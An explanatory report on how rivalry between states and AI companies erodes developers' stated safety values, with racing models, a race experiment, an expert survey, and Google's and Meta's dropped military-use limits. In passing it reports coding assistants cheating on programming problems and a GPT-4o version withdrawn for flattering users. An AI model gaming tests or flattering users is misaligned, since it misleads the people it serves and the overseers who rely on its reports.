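# How competition between states and companies pulls AI systems away from their developers' stated values: military AI and related cases

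## The layers around an AI system and how pressure passes between them

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human goals and values. Most alignment research studies how engineers train a model and whether the trained model does what they intended. But companies build these systems, other organisations use them, and governments regulate them and are often large customers. Each of these has rivals. A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restricts a military use of AI may worry that its adversaries will not. Such competition can pull an AI system away from its developer's published values even when nothing has gone wrong inside the model. Military AI provides some of the clearest cases because the customer is a state with adversaries of its own.

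A developer's stated values are the principles, usage policies and safety commitments it has published. A usage policy says what customers may do with its models, and a red line is a use that the developer says it will not permit under any contract. A safety framework is a plan that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some developers anticipate competitive pressure in these documents. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about the late stages of AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A race in this sense is a contest in which each side gains by being first and can move faster by taking less care.

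### Four layers

Decisions about an AI system fall into four layers: states, developers, the organisations that use the system, and the model itself. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. The state decides which medicines a shop may sell without a prescription. The developer that trained the assistant's model forbids its customers to use it for diagnosis. The pharmacy chain writes the assistant's instructions and wants to sell more vitamins. The model produces the answers. If a competitor's assistant starts to recommend products more freely, the chain may loosen its own instructions, and if the developer objects, the chain may look for another developer.

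Safety engineers drew layered diagrams like this long before anyone applied them to AI. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described industrial safety as a hierarchy running from government through regulators, company management and staff to the hazardous work itself. Laws and plans pass down the hierarchy, and incident reports pass up it. Rasmussen argued that researchers missed how accidents happen because they studied each level separately. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, proposed a similar scheme for AI, with levels for individuals, organisations, nations and the world. Effects run both ways between these levels. For example, a nation's laws bind a company, and a powerful enough company can influence the nation.

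Users can easily overlook the developer's layer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature of an assistant that a user meets. A change in the developer's policy reaches all users at once, whether or not any of them asked for it.

### How incentives distort values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that "incentives at one level can distort values at another", and uses social media as an example. A person opens an app wanting connection. The recommender system, the software that picks what appears on the screen, has no measure of connection, so it uses engagement (clicks, likes and time spent) instead. The company reduces engagement to a count of daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each measure is related to the one before it, but the last cannot distinguish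 friendship from compulsive scrolling. Pressure then passes back down the layers. A company that must raise revenue wants more daily users, so its engineers tune the recommender to hold people's attention for longer.

This is why an obedient model is not enough. A model can carry out its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with those of other people and institutions. The recommender that traps people in scrolling is working as intended. A trading program that kept to the letter of the financial rules while exploiting their gaps would be too. Training such systems to follow their operators more faithfully would only make them better at the harmful job. Edelman and colleagues therefore argue for full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously bringing AI systems and the institutions around them into line with what people value. They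 see two more obstacles to it. Institutions neglect shared goals when they attend only to what they can measure, as when schools pursue test scores. Elections and regulation also take years or decades to correct a mistake, while the technology changes much faster.

This work is more a research programme than a set of findings. The social media chain is an example, and Edelman and colleagues warn that real institutions do not form a strict hierarchy. That caveat is important for military AI, where the state is both the developer's regulator and its customer. A chain of distortion could well start with the state. A government might want to deter an adversary, and its defence ministry might turn that aim into a deadline for adopting AI. A procurement office might then turn the deadline into contract terms, and a developer might turn the contract into a sales target. Showing that this happened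 in a particular case would require evidence.

### Misaligned with whom?

People use the word "misalignment" for at least three different gaps, and arguments about military AI often slide from one to another.

A model may depart from what its developer intended. In the pharmacy, the assistant recommends a dose that its training should have ruled out. Most technical work on alignment concerns failures like this, but even this work has to specify what the model should be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes systems that follow a person's instructions from systems that follow the person's intentions, preferences, interests or values.

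A developer may also depart from its own stated values. For example, it might waive its published rule against diagnosis when the pharmacy chain threatens to leave. The model then does what the developer now wants.

Either of them may also depart from what the public wants or the law requires. For example, an assistant may sell vitamins to healthy people who do not need them, as instructed and within every published policy. Obeying the law does not always serve the public interest either. Hou and Green observe that social media companies may comply with every American regulation on content and still do serious damage, in the United States and in countries such as Myanmar.

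Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a simpler distinction. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Their example of a direct failure is a developer who removes race from the data of a résumé-screening program without realising that the program can infer it from names, addresses and schools. Their example of a social failure is a developer who learns that his engagement model is polarising its users politically and leaves it running. By convention, they treat whoever creates, operates and controls a system as one "operator", though they acknowledge that these may be separate bodies. In the military cases they usually are separate, and the gap between a developer and its stated values opens when the buyer wants something that conflicts with those values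 and one of them has to give way.

Suppose an elected government orders its armed forces to use a model for a lawful task that the developer's usage policy forbids, and the model performs it. The system is then misaligned with the developer's stated values but aligned with the government's orders. If the developer blocks the use, the reverse is true. Both judgments are correct in each case, so the word "misaligned" is of little use unless the writer says whose values are meant.

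Commentators used different reference points when discussing the AI developer Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of its model Claude. Gruber (2026), on his blog *Daring Fireball*, asked whether elected leaders or the chief executives of defence contractors set defence policy. A summary of a column by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *higher powers and lower macs*, granted that the company's concerns were legitimate but called its position "misaligned with reality", which judges the position against reality rather than anyone's values.

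*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. It counts a system as misaligned when the system disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. A developer fails this standard if it profits by creating undue risk for society, as does a society that unduly limits users' freedom for the sake of national security. The scheme has no separate place for the government, which acts in society's name but may break the law or go against what most citizens want.

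### Four channels of pressure

Rivalry reaches decisions about AI through four channels, and often through several together.

One way pressure reaches a developer is through a direct demand from a buyer, who makes the purchase depend on the developer's answer. In defence contracts the demand may take the form of an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. Such a demand may arise entirely from rivalry between states. A government can apply this pressure even when the developer has no competitors, because it has means of pressure that an ordinary customer lacks.

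A developer can be replaced by a more willing supplier only if it has such a competitor. The best evidence on how this kind of replacement works comes from car emissions tests, which New York State leaves to private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages, which had few customers to rely on, were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. This leniency was illegal, whereas a competitor that does without a developer's purely voluntary limit on use breaks no rule, so the pull should, if anything, be stronger. States can face replacement too. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman) cites work by the economist Guillaume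 Vuillemey on countries that relaxed their rules to attract ship registrations.

The argument that a rival will do it anyway can affect a decision-maker's reasoning before any customer has left. Ziegler and colleagues recall its use in the arms trade by Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016, who both argued that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would. The argument may be true, but it may equally be an excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people use it to justify selfish choices, and concluded that a clear social norm may limit its effect. The 2017 working-paper version was firmer, reporting that participants used the excuse where no norm existed but not where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Laboratory subjects differ greatly from defence contractors, but if the result carries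 over to companies, the argument should be less effective against a red line that a whole industry shares than against one that a single developer has drawn for itself.

Developers may also cut checks to save time, without anyone demanding it or even deciding on it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had each economised a little on loading, passenger numbers, schedules and crew routines, and none of them could see how little margin the others had left. Rasmussen called this pattern a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under competitive pressure to cut costs. For AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers who respond to a rival's announcement by releasing their own model and cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company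 that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They see a similar trade-off for countries, particularly those that believe others are not taking comparable precautions. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicts that firms will release models even when they privately understand that serious harm is probable.

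### Telling competition from other causes

A developer that drops a limit may have done so under competitive pressure. It may also have simply wanted the money, its leaders may have come to believe that working with the armed forces is right, or a new government may have changed the terms for every supplier. Competition caused the decision only if the developer would have kept the limit had no rival stood to gain from it. The same test applies to a state and its adversaries. Competition does not necessarily lower standards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome, and that analysts need to establish the effects of competition in the setting they are studying.

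The garage study is a good model of how to do that. After finding that garages in crowded markets were lenient, Bennett and colleagues checked that leniency rose with the number of nearby garages that could take customers away, rather than with the number of all nearby garages. Competition also increased leniency more for cars whose test a mechanic can easily rig than for cars whose test leaves less room for it. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. Greed alone is unlikely to produce that pattern, since a garage with loyal customers presumably likes money as much as any other.

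Military AI offers only a handful of cases to compare, not 28 million decisions, so the evidence is bound to be weaker, but the same things count. An identifiable rival should have been able to take the contract or the lead, and the decision-makers should have known of it at the time. The change should follow that rival's move. The evidence is much stronger if developers with less to lose to competitors held out longer against the same demand.

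Money is the hardest of the other explanations to separate from competition, because a developer that loses a contract to a competitor also loses money. A wish for revenue is enough to explain why a developer seeks military work. Competition becomes the better explanation when the developer accepts terms it had earlier refused, and does so after the buyer has found another supplier willing to take them. Conviction is a better explanation when leaders argued for military work before any rival took it up, or keep to their position when it loses them business. If suppliers in quite different competitive positions all shift soon after new officials arrive or issue new rules, that suggests the change of government is the cause. These causes can also combine, as when a government uses competition to put pressure on a supplier by threatening to switch to another.

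Documents can help show why a company made a decision, but some are better evidence than others. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, offer a method for tracing a company's alignment decisions to the kind of reasoning behind them, such as that of the market, the corporation, the profession or the state. An analyst can compare the company's practices with an ideal type of each, count characteristic phrases in its documents ("value for money" would point to the market), or build categories from interviews. Counting phrases looks risky when the phrase is "the race with China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI firms use talk of that race strategically, to hold off regulation, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting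 it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to build human-level AI is mostly between companies based in the United States. An executive who cites China in public may be sincere, but the statement proves little about why the company acted. A memo to colleagues from before the decision, naming the competitor and what the company would lose by refusing, is much stronger evidence.

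## Models and experiments on how rivalry lowers safety

When a garage passes a polluting car, other people breathe most of the exhaust. A company or state that builds a dangerous AI system may well be harmed by it too, so it is less obvious why competition would make it take less care. Researchers have studied this question with mathematical models, an experiment and a large survey of experts. The models provide a clear mechanism, but there is less evidence that people and companies behave this way.

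### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model that later work still cites. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, since its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

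Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Only the top two then matter, and the gap between their capabilities is the leader's lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − lead, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). So the runner-up holds back as long as

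s(1 − e) ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is lead / e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff from staying behind is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but that would not raise its expected payoff. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of almost 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from staying behind. Raising enmity to 1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

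In these examples, the leader gives up safety because the runner-up could overtake it, even though the runner-up never does. This makes evidence harder to find in real cases, because a developer may lower its standards under competitive pressure before any rival acts.

The model also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, because the runner-up sometimes does better by holding back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The estimate matters a lot because winning is worth little to a team that expects its own AI to end in disaster.

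### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for two other situations, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The second can arise when a team knows its budget and staff but not how hard the AI is to build.

The results depend on how much capability matters in the race. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability largely decides the winner, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When µ is close to 0, in the only equilibrium, no team takes any precautions. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

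| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are never less safe than teams that do. If such a team cuts safety, it slightly raises its chance of winning but adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that can see a rival close behind has a much more specific reason to cut safety. When enmity and µ are both low, however, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

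Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful step. They also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

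The result on information seems to conflict with a common argument for openness between rival states, which Sarah Kreps makes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. During that period, states have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster race with visible progress could be more stable. Both arguments can be right, because Kreps is worried about states misjudging each other and going to war, whereas the model is about carelessness in development. But a government that publishes its test results to reassure a rival also shows that rival how close the race is.

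### Which assumptions matter

The model is useful for showing which conditions lower safety, though those conditions depend on its assumptions. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or say how much a given amount of precaution slows development.

The model assumes a single prize. If several developers can profit from similar systems, a team loses less by coming second and has less reason to undercut the leader on safety. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams have no regulator, make no agreements and choose only once. It excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some officials may come close to that view. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare it to the Cold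 War slogan "Better dead than Red" in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Later models change some of these assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, probably because a firm that drops out could still be harmed by a catastrophe that a rival causes.

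In the same model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game theory to the United States and China instead of firms, much as strategists did in the early nuclear age.

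### An experiment with people

These models assume that players calculate their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed real people. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

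If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

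These rules make at least a little unsafe development very tempting. In a race of the expected nine rounds, one Unsafe choice carries a risk of less than 7% in the 60% group. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, that one choice is enough to win the whole prize instead of half.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title came from a later search for other patterns, not from a test they had planned.

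The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. In a fairly simple statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. In a fuller model, the odds were about 1.9 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was smaller still and narrowly missed statistical significance.

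The evidence about falling behind is weaker. In one model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The effect is not significant when that model leaves out the player's first-round choice, and simpler models show a slight effect in the opposite direction. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more Unsafe choices. All the models explain only a small part of the variation in players' choices.

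Fernández Domingos and Han cite older contest experiments that offer some independent support. People in them took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, although the effects varied with the rules and the participants. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With little randomness, always choosing Unsafe worked best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy the rival.

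A bigger problem is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition, so they cannot show that people would have been more careful alone. The groups also took part at different times and differed in make-up. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the gap between the groups was not significant once the analysis controlled for such differences. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a failed AI system may hurt many other people.

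### What experts expect

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

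That estimate fell to 7% when the experts imagined "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities or weapons. The experts may think competition is easier to manage than those risks. But the survey did not define these efforts, so they may have had different policies in mind.

The survey assumed that competition lowers safety, so it is not evidence for that claim. It defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, and the experts judged how harmful that would be. They rated only risks within their own expertise. When every expert picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The severity ratings also show a drawback to merging teams, which can concentrate power. The experts gave concentration of power a score of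 3.47, almost as high as competition.

### The cost of unreliable systems

One objection is that self-interest would keep safety high even under competition. An army that fields an unreliable weapon may lose battles or kill its own soldiers, and a company that sells a faulty model may lose customers.

Armstrong and colleagues' model already accounts for part of this objection. In the model, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet the leader still accepts a 60% chance of disaster when its lead is small enough. Wanting to avoid disaster is therefore not enough to prevent it if losing the race is also bad.

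The objection is stronger against the assumption that safety always slows development. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI Arms Race* pointed out that a team needs some safety for its system to work in the real world. A team gains little by skipping tests that would have found faults that stop its drone from flying. Competitors therefore have good reason to take precautions that improve performance.

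Developers have much less reason to take precautions that protect other people or guard against rare failures than to make a product that works for their customers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a collective-action problem, in which the developer that slows down bears the losses while society gets most of the benefit. The same reasoning applies more strongly to limits on use. Refusing to let a customer use a model for mass surveillance does not make the model more reliable, so the customer's wish for a product that works does not help the developer keep that limit.

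Some evidence suggests that companies cut corners even on reliability. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compared how long developers allowed for outside testing. By 2025 developers typically reported between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain some of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more of the known or easily found faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and coding assistants from several companies cheated on programming problems. This evidence does not show whether companies hurried because of rivals or simply because they wanted to start earning money. The withdrawal also shows that customers' complaints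 can lead companies to correct some faults quickly.

Armed forces that mainly fear falling behind may be slower to learn from accidents. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told TIME that accidents with weaponised AI "will happen". He acknowledged that few people in national security share his concern, because the field tends to prioritise staying ahead of competitors.

### Is there a race at all?

Some critics reject the premise that there is an AI arms race, as Scharre (2021) did in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget, which hardly suggests a race in military spending. He preferred the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces best organised to use the technology.

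Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China.

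In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In his account, only money and physical limits hold them back.

Part of this disagreement is over the term "arms race". Scharre's figure is a good reason not to apply it to military AI, but the figure doesn't measure how fast companies are trying to release models. The evidence for competition between companies is much stronger than the evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence.

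A false belief in a race can still reduce safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chooses its level of safety based on how close it thinks the runner-up is. If it wrongly believes that its rival is about to catch up, it takes an unnecessary risk. Scharre similarly warned that armed forces could cut corners on testing if they perceive an arms race. *Killer Apps* (2019), an earlier essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, also argued that talk of an arms race creates new risks. Rendall and colleagues add that such talk could be self-fulfilling if China concludes that the United States is racing and decides to respond. In these cases, better information would make everyone safer. The model usually gives the opposite result, but it assumes that whatever teams know about each other is accurate.

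### The cost of falling behind

The case for racing rests partly on real security concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have to look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them. AI might help one state find another's nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers, or disable its infrastructure with a cyberattack. A state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as completely as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If that is right, high enmity may reflect reasonable fear as well as hostility.

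A lead might even be good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead because it could later use part of a "healthy lead" to make AI safe. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since doubling the lead doubles the level of safety that the leader can maintain and still win, up to the maximum of 1. But the lead in their model comes from greater capability, which the team has without giving up any safety. A country that gets ahead by neglecting safety has already given up some of the safety that the lead was supposed to make possible.

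Rendall and colleagues raise other doubts. The leading government would have to care enough about safety to slow down, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The plan also assumes that China would not attack to stop an American breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues take the dangers of falling behind seriously, but they also oppose a bid for dominance. They argue that the leading state's AI would endanger its rivals even if the state kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it did not. They expect those rivals to threaten sabotage, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres.

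In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines whether dropping safety rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. Abiri rejects all three premises on which the case for dropping them depends: that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

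Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This gap is in test scores, and military power also depends on chips and on how well armed forces use the technology. Still, a gap that closes this quickly is a poor reason to give up safety rules in the hope of a lasting lead. A small lead is also dangerous in the model, because a leader with a close rival can take few safety precautions without falling behind.

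Abiri's reply on innovation is less conclusive. Companies report that well-designed rules can make development smoother by reducing uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found only small effects on competitiveness. But AI companies may not respond as car makers did, and a rule that delayed every new model by several months would clearly slow development. On security, Abiri argues that deregulation would first make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then give more people the means to make biological weapons, and eventually leave states unable to control the most advanced systems. A country could face all of these risks even if it won the race.

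Whether a safety rule helps depends heavily on whom it binds. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulators, but a minimum safety level is easy to add. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety was 0.2. If a minimum of 0.3 binds both teams, the runner-up cannot go below it, so the leader can raise its own safety to almost 0.5 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 50%. If the same minimum binds only the leader, the runner-up can win with safety of just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%.

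In the model, that last case justifies the fear that regulation would let a less careful rival win. But it is a reason to apply the rule to the rival too rather than drop it. A government can do that for companies within its own borders, but the United States and China would need an agreement that let each verify the other's compliance.

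## Google and Meta drop their limits on military use

Google and Meta set their own limits on military use, so they were free to remove them. In November 2024 Meta exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from its ban, and in February 2025 Google deleted its promise not to build weapons. Executives at both companies cited international competition, but other explanations also fit much of the evidence.

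### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in protest the following month. According to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, more than 4,000 people signed. Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract. Days later, Pichai published a set of principles for the company's AI work, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

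Google listed seven objectives in these principles, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance. Pichai described the principles as "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions.

The pledge allowed some military work. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge might not even have excluded Maven. It ruled out technology whose principal purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and whether that covers software that labels objects in drone footage could depend on whether its operators are choosing targets or looking for roadside bombs.

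The principles also left some room for the argument that a rival would supply the technology anyway. In deciding which uses to support, Google said it would consider whether its technology was unique or generally available, and whether it was offering a general-purpose tool or custom work. But it made no such allowance in the four exclusions, which, read literally, barred Google from weapons work even if every competitor was selling weapons.

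Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had obtained a broader promise when he joined the company. According to Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Google agreed never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes.

### What Google changed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad tenets, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

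| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles |
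| Risky projects | Proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks |

The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quoted a new commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google had already promised "appropriate human direction and control" in 2018, and it already weighed benefits against risks. But the 2018 principles also ruled out some projects however large their benefits. For example, Google would have had to refuse if an army fighting a lawful war asked it for software to guide missiles. Google can now accept such a request if it judges that the benefits are large enough.

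In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Hassabis explained the change. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as common as mobile phones, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks for its safe use. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not name China or any competing company.

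Hassabis was more direct in an interview the following week. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He thought circumstances had changed, because many Chinese and Western developers now offered capable models and geopolitics had shifted.

These two reasons are in tension. If AI models have become a commodity, Google's decision to help or refuse an army makes little difference, because the army can get similar models elsewhere. Democracies would then have no urgent need for Google's help. Both reasons could be partly true, because ordinary models may be plentiful while the best ones, and the data centres to run them, are scarce. But Manyika and Hassabis did not make that argument. Competition between states also does not readily explain why Google needed to drop its exclusion on surveillance that violates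 accepted norms, unless Google thought its general commitment to human rights already covered it.

In another part of the interview, published as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race, and that rules on AI only work if most countries agree to them. A company can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that its own withdrawal would not slow the race down, but if every competitor reasons this way, none withdraws.

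### Did competition cause Google's change?

Google's 2018 pledge set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft, as *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* points out. Google let the Maven contract go in 2018 even though it had competitors willing to do military work, so their existence cannot by itself explain why it acted differently seven years later.

The developers of competing AI models had loosened their limits more recently. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta made its exception that November. Google came third. It may have feared being left out, but the same order would also be expected if opinion across the industry had shifted, or if each company found the change easier to defend once another had made it.

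Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the revision came only weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The change of government may help explain why Google acted in February, but it doesn't explain the wider trend, because OpenAI and Meta both changed their policies while Joe Biden was president.

By 2025, according to Time, Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Those sales did not necessarily break the 2018 principles, which allowed a good deal of military work. But a company with military customers has a reason to remove a rule that might keep it from winning future contracts, even if no competitor is bidding for them.

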